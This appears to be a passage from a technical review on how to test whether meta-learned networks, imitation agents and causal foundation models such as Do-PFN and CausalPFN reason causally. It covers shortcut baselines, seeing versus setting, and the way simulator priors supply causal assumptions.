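Even this result has another possible explanation. In every graph, arrows run from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and neither version of the work mentions shuffling the variables before the network receives them. If they were not shuffled, the network's first input was always X2 and its last was always X5. Over many episodes, the network could learn that X5 never affects the other variables, and that if X2 and X4 are correlated, X4 is not the cause. This explanation is also an inference from the published set-up. Keeping renumbered copies of the test graphs out of training does not rule it out, because arrows still run from lower to higher numbers in both the training and test graphs.

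When every relevant variable is visible, knowing the order makes the whole causal graph identifiable from ordinary observational data. The difficult part of causal discovery is finding out which way the arrows point, and once the order is known, only regression remains. For each variable, we can find the weighted sum of the lower-numbered variables that best predicts it, and the weights in that sum are the weights of the arrows. In the worked quiz, the best prediction of X5 from the other four is X3 − X1, which is its true equation.

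A much cruder use of the order can also beat the associative baseline. Suppose that X2 = X1, X3 = −X2 and X4 = −X2 − X3, each with equal noise, that X5 is unconnected, and that the quiz sets X3 to −5. The baseline predicts 3.3 for X2 and 1.7 for X4, so it picks X2. But X2 is a cause of X3, so setting X3 does not change it, and the average reward is 0. A network that flips the signs in the sample where X3 was +5, but ignores all variables numbered lower than X3, picks X4, whose mean under the intervention is 5.

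This crude rule scores the same as the baseline when the quiz variable has no causes, because no lower-numbered variable is then correlated with it. Any advantage the rule has must come from cases in which the quiz variable has a cause. Dasgupta and colleagues offer this same pattern as evidence of causal reasoning, but the pattern alone cannot show whether a network works with a causal graph or reverses a sample and skips some of the positions. They do not report how such a rule would score on the 408 test graphs, and it might do much worse than the network did.

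The network could also discover causal direction without relying on the numbering. Suppose that X2 has no causes and causes X3 with a weight of 1. In cases where X2 is 5, X3 will average 5. In cases where X3 is 5, X2 will average only 2.5, because the noise in X3 accounts for the other half. Conditional samples make this asymmetry easy to see, and it reveals which variable is the cause. A network that used it would be doing real causal discovery, but only with the help of the assumption that both variables have the same amount of noise, which held in every system here.

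Reshuffling the variables in every episode would help to separate these explanations. If networks trained that way still beat the associative baseline, their success cannot come from the numbering. The numbering matters less for the interventional networks, since setting a variable to +5 and seeing which others change reveals the direction of causation.

### Interventions during training

Dasgupta and colleagues wrote that the network in the first experiment could reason about cause and effect "using observational data alone". This is true within an episode, but every training episode ended with a quiz in which the environment actually set one variable to −5 and rewarded the network with the value of another. The outer loop used those rewards to adjust the weights. Ten million training steps, at five steps per episode, come to at least two million interventions, or more than 30 for each training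 graph.

Picking X5 in the worked quiz would have earned the network a reward of about 0, and training would have made that choice less likely in similar situations. Picking X4 would have earned about 5. From such rewards, the network could learn that variables numbered below the quiz variable don't respond to it, or that relying on a correlation due to a common cause earns no reward in a quiz. It then needed the conditional samples only to work out which of the many possible graphs it was facing.

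This result is therefore consistent with Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem that observational data rarely determine the effects of interventions. The network had observational data about the new system and assumptions learned from millions of interventions on related systems. A statistician gets her assumptions from outside knowledge and can write them down, whereas the network's are somewhere in its weights. The network's assumptions happened to be correct for the test graphs, which came from the same family as the training graphs, with the same noise and the same possible arrows. Dasgupta and colleagues claim only this kind of transfer when they say that such networks can solve new problems "in or near the training distribution".

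### What the network might contain

The experiments support the claims of accuracy and generalisation, at least within this family of systems. They leave the claim of use unsettled, because Dasgupta and colleagues did not examine the network's activations. Its 192 hidden units might encode the weights of the arrows, four sets of readings, or some mixture of the two. Finding out would require editing the activations and seeing which answers changed. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, which Dasgupta co-wrote, acknowledges that meta-learning never yields a formula that researchers could inspect. It adds that even a fully trained network may not have found the best method, and that in some reported cases training failed to find it. Yet it presents the 2019 experiments as examples of reasoning with a model of the world, without mentioning that the networks might have reversed a stored reading.

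Independent checks of the work are scarce. A notebook in *causal-meta-rl* (threewisemonkeys-as, 2021) re-implements it and adds experiments "to evaluate the central claim", but the accompanying description gives no results.

Sauter, Acar and Francois-Lavet (2023) made the causal part of the problem more explicit in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery*, which used meta-reinforcement learning to learn a method for uncovering the causal structure itself. This is harder to do with a lookup rule than answering a question about a single intervention, because the readings must still be turned into a graph. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* (2025) instead trains one network to turn a dataset directly into predictions about interventions, averaging over the graphs that could have produced the data without calculating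 the probability of each. The network is deliberately designed to perform amortised inference, and good predictions from it would leave the question of how it works internally as open as it is for the 2019 networks.

Some recent AI agents keep an explicit causal graph that anyone can read. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), research agents had to recover a causal graph from observational data and a limited number of interventions. One agent intervened on two variables, X0 and X16, compared the variables that responded with those that should have responded according to its current graph, and added the one missing arrow, from X15 to X14. Another made substantial progress, then got stuck on a graph seven corrections away from the true one and concluded that this graph was "the best achievable".

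## Designing behavioural tests that a correlational predictor fails

The 2019 networks' scores could not rule out the remember-and-reverse shortcut, because nobody had scored that shortcut on the same quizzes. A tester can avoid this problem by working out what each rival explanation predicts before looking at the network's answers. The table lists six steps for doing this, in order.

| Step | What it rules out | What remains possible |
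|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the associative baseline | Guessing and pure correlation, if the network does better | Shortcuts that use the results of experiments |
| 2. Score simple shortcuts on the same cases | Those particular shortcuts | Shortcuts that nobody thought of |
| 3. Keep only cases where the rivals give different answers | A high score that comes from easy cases | A rule that happens to give the causal answer in these cases |
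| 4. Hold out causal links as well as examples | Memory of which variable affects which | A shortcut that works for any pair of variables |
| 5. Compare seeing a value with setting the same value | A predictor that treats seeing and setting alike | A network that merely reacts to the signal for "set" |
| 6. Change the equations that link the variables | Rules that suit one kind of equation, such as sign reversal | Amortised inference that stretches to the new equations |

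### Baselines and the cases that separate them

A network that relies on correlation is wrong by 12 points in the exercise example but might make no errors on systems without confounders, so the baseline has to be calculated for the systems in the test. If the exact calculation is too hard, a strong predictor trained on plenty of observational data can provide the baseline instead.

Random guessing can score surprisingly high. In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) gave language models a limited number of experiments and asked them for the causal graph. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows that the model found. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%. Random graphs, which use no data, scored 23.6%, because the true graphs had so many arrows that guesses often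 hit one. A standard statistical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing experiments scored 42.7%. Deb and colleagues present these figures as an audit of their benchmark and are now recalibrating it.

The third step matters because correlational and causal reasoning often give the same answer. Suppose correlation gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. A network that relies on it will score 80%, and one that reasons causally but errs in 10% of cases will score 90%. On the 20 cases where correlation gives the wrong answer, the first network will score 0% and the second about 90%.

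### An agent that learned by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues took most of these steps with an agent they trained to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new graph, weights and noise. The expert set each variable to 4 or −4 before learning which one to raise as far as possible. In the tests, D was E's main cause, whereas in the training records D never influenced E, even indirectly, although a common cause could make the two correlate.

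The agent received the variables in fixed positions, and nothing in its design made them interchangeable. If it had memorised which variables were worth setting when E was the goal, it would have ignored D. The arrows also followed a new random order in each episode, so the agent could not infer their direction from the positions, as may have been possible in 2019. It still earned close to the best possible reward on the test systems, whether the best variable to set was D or one of D's causes.

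Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four simple rules:

- The value rule repeats whichever intervention gave the goal its highest value.
- The change rule picks the intervention that changed the goal most, and reverses its sign if the goal fell.
- The total-correlation rule fits a separate regression line from each variable to the goal, then sets the variable with the steepest slope.
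- The partial-correlation rule does the same with a single regression, so that each slope allows for the other variables.

The agent's choices matched the optimal policy significantly more often than any of these rules. This is good evidence that the agent was not using the change rule, the same remember-and-reverse shortcut that casts doubt on the 2019 results. The shortcut fails here because each variable passes through a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and divides negative ones by five.

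Suppose D affects E with a weight of 1.5, A affects E with a weight of 0.8, and there is no noise. When the expert set D to −4, E moved to only −1.2, a fifth of the −6 that the weight alone would give. When the expert set A to 4, E moved to 3.2. Both the value rule and the change rule will set A to 4 again, but the right choice is to set D to 4, which brings E to 6.

A slightly better shortcut, which multiplies every fall by five before comparing, would get this right, because D's −1.2 would count as 6 and exceed A's 3.2. It still needs no graph, but it fails when D acts on E through C, because the shrinking then happens twice. With weights of 1.5 on both arrows, setting D to −4 moves E to −0.36, which the shortcut counts as 1.8, although setting D to 4 would bring E to 9. The agent's high reward when the best variable acted on E through D is some evidence against this shortcut, but Lampinen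 and colleagues did not score the shortcut.

The two correlation rules are weaker baselines than the associative baseline of 2019, because they had only the few readings from one episode, while the 2019 baseline used the exact correlations of each system. In a linear version of the task, all the baselines came closer to the expert, as we would expect, since the change rule would be perfect there without noise. The agent still matched the expert better than it matched the baselines. Any advantage the agent had over the change rule in that version must come from coping better with noise.

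In further runs, Lampinen and colleagues removed the agent's experiments or let it watch the undisturbed system instead. Its reward dropped sharply in both cases, though less when it could watch. The agent was therefore using the results of its interventions, not just habits from training. However, shortcuts also need those results, so these runs do not rule them out.

Generalisation also depended on the variety of training graphs. The original training set allowed 1,277 different graphs. With 428, the agent still handled some new links, but less well. With 195, it did poorly and got worse at the test systems as training went on, a sign of memorisation. Anyone who claims that a network generalises to new links should therefore report how many graphs it trained on.

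For the last step in the table, Lampinen and colleagues trained the agent on linear systems and tested it on non-linear ones, where it earned more than 75% of the optimal reward. They report only the reward for this test, not how closely the agent matched the simple rules, so we can't tell how much of that reward sign reversal would have earned.

### Choosing experiments from a cue

Setting all five variables in turn is a fixed routine, so another test required the agent to be selective. There were ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The expert experimented only on the marked variables. Lampinen and colleagues kept some sets of five out of training and counted a success only if the agent set every marked variable once and no others. The agent soon did this reliably with the held-out sets, then used the results to reach its goal.

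They describe this as adaptive experimentation, but "set each marked variable once" is enough to pass, and the agent did not have to decide which experiment would tell it most. Its wide lead over the correlation rules in this test is also less impressive than it looks. With five irrelevant variables and few readings, at least one of them will often correlate with the goal by chance. Regression then exaggerates it, because

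slope = correlation × (spread of the goal / spread of the variable)

and the irrelevant variables had a smaller spread on average.

### When explanations supply the missing information

Sometimes no amount of training data can show which feature matters. In another task, the agent earned a reward for picking an object that differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture all at once, so the rewards could not show which of the three counted. Some agents also had to predict a sentence about each object, such as one saying that its shape was unique, which supplied the missing information. Lampinen and colleagues then offered objects that were each unique in only one respect. Agents trained on sentences about shape picked the object with the unique shape, and those trained on sentences about texture picked the one with the unique texture.

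A similar task tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. In each game, one feature determined which object earned a reward. The model could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which feature mattered, and then had to choose among three new objects. Its prompt contained four example games in which the reward depended on only two of the features, and the test used the third. The model succeeded when the examples included explanations and written reasoning, but not without them. It also scored far above the 25% expected by chance when the final choice included a fourth object.

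Changing the worked games showed that the model depended closely on them. Originally, the expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture. In a variant, the expert stopped after finding the right feature. When texture was held out for the test, these examples never showed a trial of texture or two failures in a row, and the model's success on texture fell sharply. The model could apply a search pattern it had seen to a new feature, but it did not add a further step to the search.

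Lampinen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that learning from records is as good as learning by acting, or that confounding is no longer a problem. They expect networks that also train by acting to develop more robust strategies. They tested only small graphs without cycles and gave the agent exactly one input for each variable, so they leave open whether the results extend to more realistic systems.

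### Seeing and setting: the experiments on rats

The fifth step has a precedent in animal psychology. In *Causal Reasoning in Rats*, Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann (2006) taught rats that a light sometimes came before a tone and sometimes before sugar water, and that a noise always came with sugar water. They then gave each rat a lever. When one rat pressed its lever, the tone played for that rat and for a second rat in a neighbouring cage, whose lever did nothing.

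A rat that hears the tone without having produced it has reason to think that the light came on, and so to expect sugar, but a rat that produced the tone by pressing a lever does not. The rats that pressed the lever put their noses in the feeder less during the tone than the rats that only heard it (p < 0.05, with 23 rats in the analysis). Whether the rats had produced the sound made no difference with the noise, which signalled sugar directly. It also made no difference in a second experiment, in which the tone had come before the light and the light before the sugar, so that producing the tone should lead to sugar.

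A simpler explanation is that a rat can't have its nose in the feeder while it is pressing the lever. Blaisdell and colleagues argued against this because rats that produced the noise visited the feeder no less often. Total lever presses were also similar whether rats produced the tone (21 on average) or only heard it (19). But the totals do not show what the rats were doing while the tone played. Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009), in *"Causal reasoning" in rats*, repeated the work and found that feeder visits during the sounds were low where lever pressing was high.

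The repeat did not settle the matter. Dwyer and Burgess (2011), in *Rational Accounts of Animal Behaviour?*, admit that it failed to reproduce the contrast between the tone and control conditions, which the causal explanation needs. They also accept that competing responses do not prove an absence of causal reasoning. For example, someone turning on a sprinkler at the front of the house cannot also be taking in the washing at the back, whatever she understands about rain. They prefer the competing-response account because it is simpler.

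Bowers and Timberlake (2018), in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, replicated the original effect in 20 rats while recording behaviour continuously. In the ten seconds before the tone, rats that were about to produce it visited the feeder more than the others did. Even rats whose lever did nothing showed a similar rise and fall in feeder visits around each press, although they had caused no tone to reason about. Bowers and Timberlake conclude that pressing the lever is one stage in a sequence of feeding behaviour, and that neither causal models nor competing responses explain the pattern.

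So the two groups of rats differed in more than who had caused the tone. With a network, a tester can remove such differences by running it twice from the same internal state and changing only the signal for "seen" or "set". The rat experiments also show the value of control cases, in which this signal should make no difference. In the exercise example, the predicted chance of good health should drop from 72% when the network is told that a person exercises to 60% when it is told that somebody made her exercise. But age has no causes in that graph, so the chance for a young person is 78% whether we observe her age or imagine setting it. A network that has only learned to lower its answer at the word "set" will get the age case wrong.

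### Mistaking an action for evidence

Networks that act can also fail this comparison by treating their own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A network trained to predict the expert's records learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the network has to choose without information about the prize's location, it picks at random. If it then treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it predicts with certainty that the prize is in the box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

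The error is the one from the exercise example. Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box that somebody opens:

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2

The expert's choice is evidence about θ because θ influenced it. The network's choice is an intervention, so it carries no such evidence.

A second example shows how the mistake can survive contrary experience. A gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose that a network pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The chance that arm 3 is the best should drop from 20% to about 8%. But a deluded network also counts the pull itself as a sign of expert knowledge:

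0.6 × 0.25 / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

A player that treats its own pulls as observations raises its confidence in arm 3 to 33% after a loss. In one run simulated by Ortega and colleagues, such a player pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, though arm 1 was the best. In the three runs where the player treated its own pulls as interventions, it had mostly settled on arm 1 by the end.

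A simple test compares the network's next predictions after it sees an action and its result in an expert's record with its predictions after it takes the same action itself and gets the same result. The predictions should differ whenever the expert knew something that the network does not. If losing makes the network more confident in its own choice, the network has failed the test.

More records of the same kind do not fix the problem, because the hidden knowledge still influences every recorded action. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the network act and then training it on what the expert would have done at that point, which requires an expert to be available during training. The problem does not arise if nothing hidden influences the expert's actions. The expert that Lampinen and colleagues used chose its first variable and the sign of each intervention at random, so its experiments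 give no false evidence to an agent that copies them.

### Separating poor experiments from poor inference

An agent that chooses its own experiments can fail because it collected too little evidence or because it drew the wrong conclusion. Psychologists study both kinds of failure with the "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Depending on the rule in use, it takes either one blicket or two to light the machine.

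Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, point out that rewarding an agent for lighting the machine would teach it nothing about causes, since it could always put every block on. The agent must instead be tested on which blocks are blickets, the ones that make the machine light up. In their study, 85 children aged four and five experimented with three blocks. On average the children lit the machine within half a minute but kept playing for minutes afterwards. Of those who had first seen demonstrations of both possible rules for how blickets light the machine, 71% gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of those who had seen ambiguous demonstrations. Many children also tried the same blocks in a different order, which the ideal strategies used for comparison did not include.

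Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, gave a symbolic version of the task to reinforcement-learning networks. Those with memory did well if training had covered every possibility, but none did well on possibilities held out of training. Kosoy and colleagues suspect memorisation, but note that the networks had only a handful of possibilities to learn from. Another network was trained to imitate records of random play, which often moved on to the quiz too soon, and it scored 0.16 out of 3. With 15 forced steps of exploration before the quiz, it scored 2.37, so most of its original failure was due to a shortage of evidence.

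Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared people with language models in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. They used four objects and told neither group in advance which rule applied. A trial counted as a full success only if the answer named both the right objects and the right rule, which a random guess had a 1 in 32 chance of doing.

| | Both objects needed | Either object enough |
|---|---|---|
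| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Averaging the two columns would hide how the models fail. DeepSeek Reasoner got every trial right when either object was enough, but only a third of the other trials. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) also cites a 2025 finding that language-model agents reliably infer "either" rules but fail on "both" rules, as adults tend to. The two rules predict the same result when both objects are on the machine and different results when only one is, so only trials with a single object can correct this bias.

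Samiei and colleagues also had some adults watch another person's tests. When both objects were needed, 45% of the watchers identified the objects, compared with 69% of those who experimented for themselves. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. The same setup would be useful for networks, because if a weak model succeeds when given a strong model's experiments, its problem is choosing experiments.

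Both kinds of failure appear in current benchmarks. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score an agent's answer separately from the causal graph and equations it recovers. They identify stopping too soon as a major weakness and find that making agents check their conclusions for consistency helps. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) reports a failure to use evidence that the model already has. When a prompt contained both observational records and experimental results, the records suppressed the model's use of the experiments. Doubling the number of experiments from two to four did not help, and the model got 4 of 8 answers right, with 2 pointing the wrong way. Erasing the observational records did help, and the model then got 7 of 9 right.

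## Finding where the causal information came from

When a prompt includes the results of experiments, a model can take a causal answer from them. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational records almost never determine the answers to all interventional questions, so when a model answers correctly from a prompt that contains only such records, part of the answer must have another source. That source may be interventions during training, as with the 2019 agents, assumptions that a designer built into the training, or something the user tells the network, such as which variable is the treatment.

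Causal foundation models estimate the effect of a treatment in a new dataset without retraining. They are good for practising how to find the source of causal information because they learn from simulated causal models, and anyone can read the simulator's code to see what it assumes. They belong to a class called prior-data fitted networks, which take in a whole table of data and predict an outcome for a new row. The "prior" is the range of causal models in the simulator and how often the simulator draws each one.

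### Training on simulated interventions

Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, describe one of the earliest of these models. Each round of its training has four steps:

1. The simulator draws a causal model at random, with its graph, equations and noise.
2. It runs the model undisturbed to produce a table of observational data. Each row gives one simulated individual's treatment (yes or no), outcome and other recorded characteristics, known as covariates.
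3. It generates new individuals from the same causal model and records their covariates. It then sets their treatment from outside, ignoring the treatment's usual causes, and computes the outcome.
4. The network receives the observational table, a new individual's covariates and the treatment, and predicts the outcome. The training procedure compares this prediction with the simulated outcome and adjusts the weights.

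Robertson and colleagues repeated this over millions of causal models, which took 48 hours on one graphics card for a network with 7.3 million weights. The weights then stay fixed. A user supplies a table of real patients and asks what would happen to a particular kind of patient under treatment.

The causal information enters in step 3. If the simulator did not intervene on the treatment in that step, the network would learn only to predict outcomes for people whose treatment came about in the usual way. TabPFN, whose design Do-PFN largely copies, is purely predictive in this way. Real data could not easily replace the simulator there. Stith and colleagues explain that training needs reliable outcomes for every combination of covariates and treatment, and real records show each person under only one treatment.

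### Why the result approximates Bayesian inference

The network gives a probability to every possible outcome. Its penalty in each round is −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose that many rounds produce nearly the same table and question, and that the patient recovers in 60% of them. Predicting a 60% chance of recovery gives the lowest possible average penalty, 0.673, while predicting 72% gives 0.706.

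Those rounds come from different causal models. How many come from a particular model depends on how often the simulator draws it and how likely it is to produce that table. Bayes' rule multiplies the same two factors to work out how probable a model is after seeing the data. The best possible answer is therefore

P(y | do(t), x, D) = Σ P(y | do(t), x, M) × P(M | D)

where y is the outcome, t the treatment, x the covariates, D the table and M a causal model. The sum runs over all the causal models in the simulator.

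This is amortised inference over whole datasets. The trained network goes from table to answer in a single pass, without estimating P(M | D) or listing any causal models. Robertson and colleagues proved that their training minimises the gap between the network's predictions and the true results of interventions, averaged over the simulator's causal models. They point out that the proof does not make every causal effect estimable. The proof also guarantees little about kinds of table that the simulator rarely produces.

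### A correlation of 0.8

Suppose X and Y each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The simulator contains three explanations, all with normally distributed noise.

| Explanation | Equations | Prior weight | Mean of Y if somebody sets X to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | Y = 0.8X + noise | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Y causes X | X = 0.8Y + noise | 1/4 | 0 |
| U causes both | X = √0.8 U + noise, Y = √0.8 U + noise | 1/4 | 0 |

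With the right amount of noise in each equation, all three produce exactly the same distribution of records. No table can favour one of them, so their weights after seeing the data are the same as before. A perfectly trained network will answer

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.4

which is wrong under every one of the three explanations.

More data will not help. Increasing the number of rows from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the correlation from about 0.04 to about 0.004, but the effect is still equally likely to be 0.8 or 0, so its standard deviation stays at 0.4.

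The example also shows how to trace an answer to its sources. The 0.8 comes from the table, and the factor of a half comes from the designer. If the correlation in the table were 0.6, the answer would be 0.3. If the designer retrained the network with a weight of 0.9 on "X causes Y", the answer for the original table would be 0.72. Retraining with a different prior and testing on the same large table therefore shows how much the prior contributes.

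Another useful test uses two systems that produce the same records but in which the same intervention has different effects. A network that sees only the records must give the same answer for both, so if it gets both right, it has some other source of information, such as the order of the columns.

If the noise were not normal, someone with a large table could work out which way the arrow points between X and Y, but only by assuming that the equations are linear, the noise terms are independent, and X and Y have no common cause.

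Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. Suppose an effect is identifiable under certain assumptions, and the real system satisfies them. If the prior also gives weight to systems that break the assumptions but produce the same records, the estimate will settle on an average over both kinds of system, which is wrong unless the errors happen to cancel. They conclude that a prior should exclude the systems that break the assumptions.

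That advice has a drawback. A network whose prior contains only "X causes Y" will predict 0.8, which is correct if X does cause Y and off by 0.8 if it doesn't. A network with the broader prior is off by 0.4 either way. The narrow prior gives a lower average squared error only if the chance that X causes Y is above 75%. Robertson and colleagues chose a broad prior so that the network's predictions would reflect the uncertainty when the data don't determine an effect. In their tests the predictions did so, though they were slightly underconfident when the effect was identifiable.

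Another option is to report only the range of possible effects, which in this example is 0 to 0.8. Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to do this in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*. The user sets a limit on how strong hidden confounding might be, and the network estimates the lowest and highest effects compatible with the data. They chose to report only bounds because the distribution of the effect between them is "purely driven by the prior construction".

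### What three priors assume

Stith and colleagues compare Do-PFN with two other causal foundation models, CausalPFN and CausalFM. The differences between them concern three settings in which an effect is identifiable:

- In the back-door setting, the table includes every confounder, as when age is the only one and we know everybody's age. The adjustment formula then applies.
- In the instrumental-variable setting, there are hidden confounders, but something unrelated to them changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. If a lottery for free gym membership raises the share who exercise by 20 points and the share who are healthy by 2, exercise is worth 2/20, or 10 points.
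- In the front-door setting, there are again hidden confounders, but the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step that they do not affect.

| Model | Causal models in the prior | Hidden confounders | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | Random graphs, whether or not the effect is identifiable | Allowed | Outcome under a given treatment |
| CausalPFN | Back-door only | Excluded | Average outcome under a given treatment |
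| CausalFM | A separate network for each of the three settings | Excluded in the back-door network, allowed in the other two | Difference that the treatment makes |

In CausalPFN's simulator, the chance of treatment depends only on the recorded covariates. Danisman, Zhang and colleagues note in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) that this rules out hidden confounding by design, and that the estimates are valid only for data that also have no hidden confounding.

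The user supplies causal information as well. A CausalFM user has to choose the setting, which requires knowing, for example, whether the lottery affects health only through exercise. Even in the simplest request, the user specifies which column is the treatment and which is the outcome. A later model, *Use What You Know*, also accepts partial information about which variables lie upstream of which. Stith and colleagues report that this improves its estimates considerably, so the model was evidently not getting all of that information from the data.

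A simulator can even supply information that no experiment could. In the randomised trial in which half of each group survives, the treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half. The difference lies in the correlation ρ between each patient's outcome with treatment and without it. The variance of the individual effects is

σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the outcome with and without treatment, both 0.5 here. The variance is therefore 0 if ρ = 1 and 1 if ρ = −1. Danisman and colleagues train networks on both outcomes of each simulated patient, so that the networks can learn this correlation. When the data fit several values of ρ equally well, as in the trial, the network's choice among them comes entirely from the simulator.

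### Benchmarks and wrong priors

Stith and colleagues compared the three models on two datasets derived from a 1986 study of job training, one with 16,177 people and the other with 2,675. The covariates follow those of real people, but a generative model produced the outcomes, so the true effects are known. The table gives each model's error in estimating the average effect, as a fraction of the true effect, averaged over ten simulated versions of each dataset.

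| Method | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Separate predictors for treated and untreated people | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Weighting people by how unlikely their treatment was | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Always answering "no effect" would score 1, and Do-PFN and CausalFM did only slightly better. Stith and colleagues attribute the two models' errors to systematically shrinking the effect towards zero. If training raised earnings by $1,000, an error of 0.88 in that direction would mean an estimate of $120. CausalPFN was about as accurate as the best traditional methods and much faster. It took 18 seconds, while the separate predictors took half an hour, most of it spent on tuning.

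The benchmark suits CausalPFN because its outcomes depend only on recorded covariates, as CausalPFN's prior assumes. But Stith and colleagues also tested the back-door version of CausalFM, which makes the same identifying assumption, and it did worst. The rest of the prior or the training must therefore matter too. Cresswell, one of the benchmark's three authors, also co-wrote the CausalPFN paper, though the traditional methods did slightly better in this benchmark than in that paper.

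The ranking also changes from test to test. Ma and colleagues simulated outcomes for another dataset from the same job-training study and measured each model's error in estimating effects for people with particular covariates. The errors were 0.478 for CausalFM, 0.482 for Do-PFN and 0.528 for CausalPFN. On a collection of ten other datasets, CausalPFN had by far the lowest error at 0.239, compared with 0.638 for CausalFM and 0.857 for Do-PFN.

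Ma and colleagues also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. They generated data with hidden confounders, then compared a CausalFM network trained for the correct setting with one trained for the back-door setting.

| Data | Correct setting | Back-door setting |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable | 0.422 | 0.489 |
| Front-door | 0.847 | 0.876 |

The wrong assumption raised the error by 16% in one case and 3% in the other. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the correct assumption matters. The evidence is weak for the front-door data, because the correct network's error varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 0.34. The small increase in error may mean that the hidden confounding was mild, or that most of the error had other causes.

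Do-PFN, whose prior allows hidden confounding, scored 0.523 and 1.274 in the same two settings, which is worse than CausalFM did with the wrong assumption. This comparison favours CausalFM, because it was trained on data from the same kind of simulator as the test data. A fairer test of an assumption would keep the simulator fixed and gradually strengthen the hidden confounding until the back-door network failed badly.

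### When the data could correct the prior

In the 0.8 example, no amount of data can correct the prior. A prior can also mislead a network when the effect is identifiable, because the data may overcome it only slowly. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, measured how much confounding by recorded variables the simulators typically produce. Their measure is

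Δ = average effect of treatment − difference between treated and untreated people

with the outcome scaled to a standard deviation of 1. In the exercise example, the effect is 10 points and the observed difference is 34, so Δ is −24 points, or about −0.48 after scaling.

The analysis covered 512 simulated datasets for each of TabPFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM, with 10,000 people in each dataset. Values of Δ clustered closely around zero, so a dataset like the exercise example would be unusual. When a simulator draws the rules for treatment and outcome separately, the two rarely depend on the same covariates.

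A network trained on such datasets will tend to estimate effects as if there were little confounding. In the exercise example, this would shift its estimate from 10 points towards 34. Random error halves each time the data quadruples, but this bias may shrink more slowly or, with some priors, not at all. Melnychuk and colleagues could not calculate the exact size of the bias for these networks, and they acknowledge that CausalPFN and CausalFM may already partly correct for it. CausalPFN's good benchmark score also shows that a prior with little confounding does not always lead to poor estimates.

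Their correction also uses each person's chance of receiving the treatment. In an extreme case, a network might ignore age altogether and predict good health for 72% of exercisers and 38% of non-exercisers. The correction measures the gap between each group's actual and predicted health, giving more weight to people whose choice to exercise or not was unusual for their age.

| Group | People | Actual minus predicted | Weight | Contribution |
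|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exercise | 400 | +8 points | 1/0.8 | +4 |
| Old, exercise | 100 | −32 points | 1/0.2 | −16 |
| Young, do not exercise | 100 | +32 points | −1/0.2 | −16 |
| Old, do not exercise | 400 | −8 points | −1/0.8 | +4 |

Each contribution is the gap times the weight times the group's share of the 1,000 people. The contributions add up to −24 points, and 34 − 24 = 10, which is the true effect.

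This correction still assumes that age is the only confounder. It can repair a poor estimate of an effect only if the effect is already identifiable. It also needs good estimates of each person's chance of treatment. In tests with more than 5,000 people, TabPFN's estimates were poor when that chance was close to 0 or 1.

### Causal reasoning or borrowed assumptions

*DCD-PFN* (2026), a paper about a network that recovers causal graphs, criticises Do-PFN and CausalFM for "black-box fitting", which it contrasts with explicitly discovering causal structure. Stith and colleagues mention the opposite argument, that networks which estimate effects also discover causal structure implicitly, because the best answer averages over possible graphs. Accurate estimates don't show which view is right, because amortised inference may or may not involve a graph.

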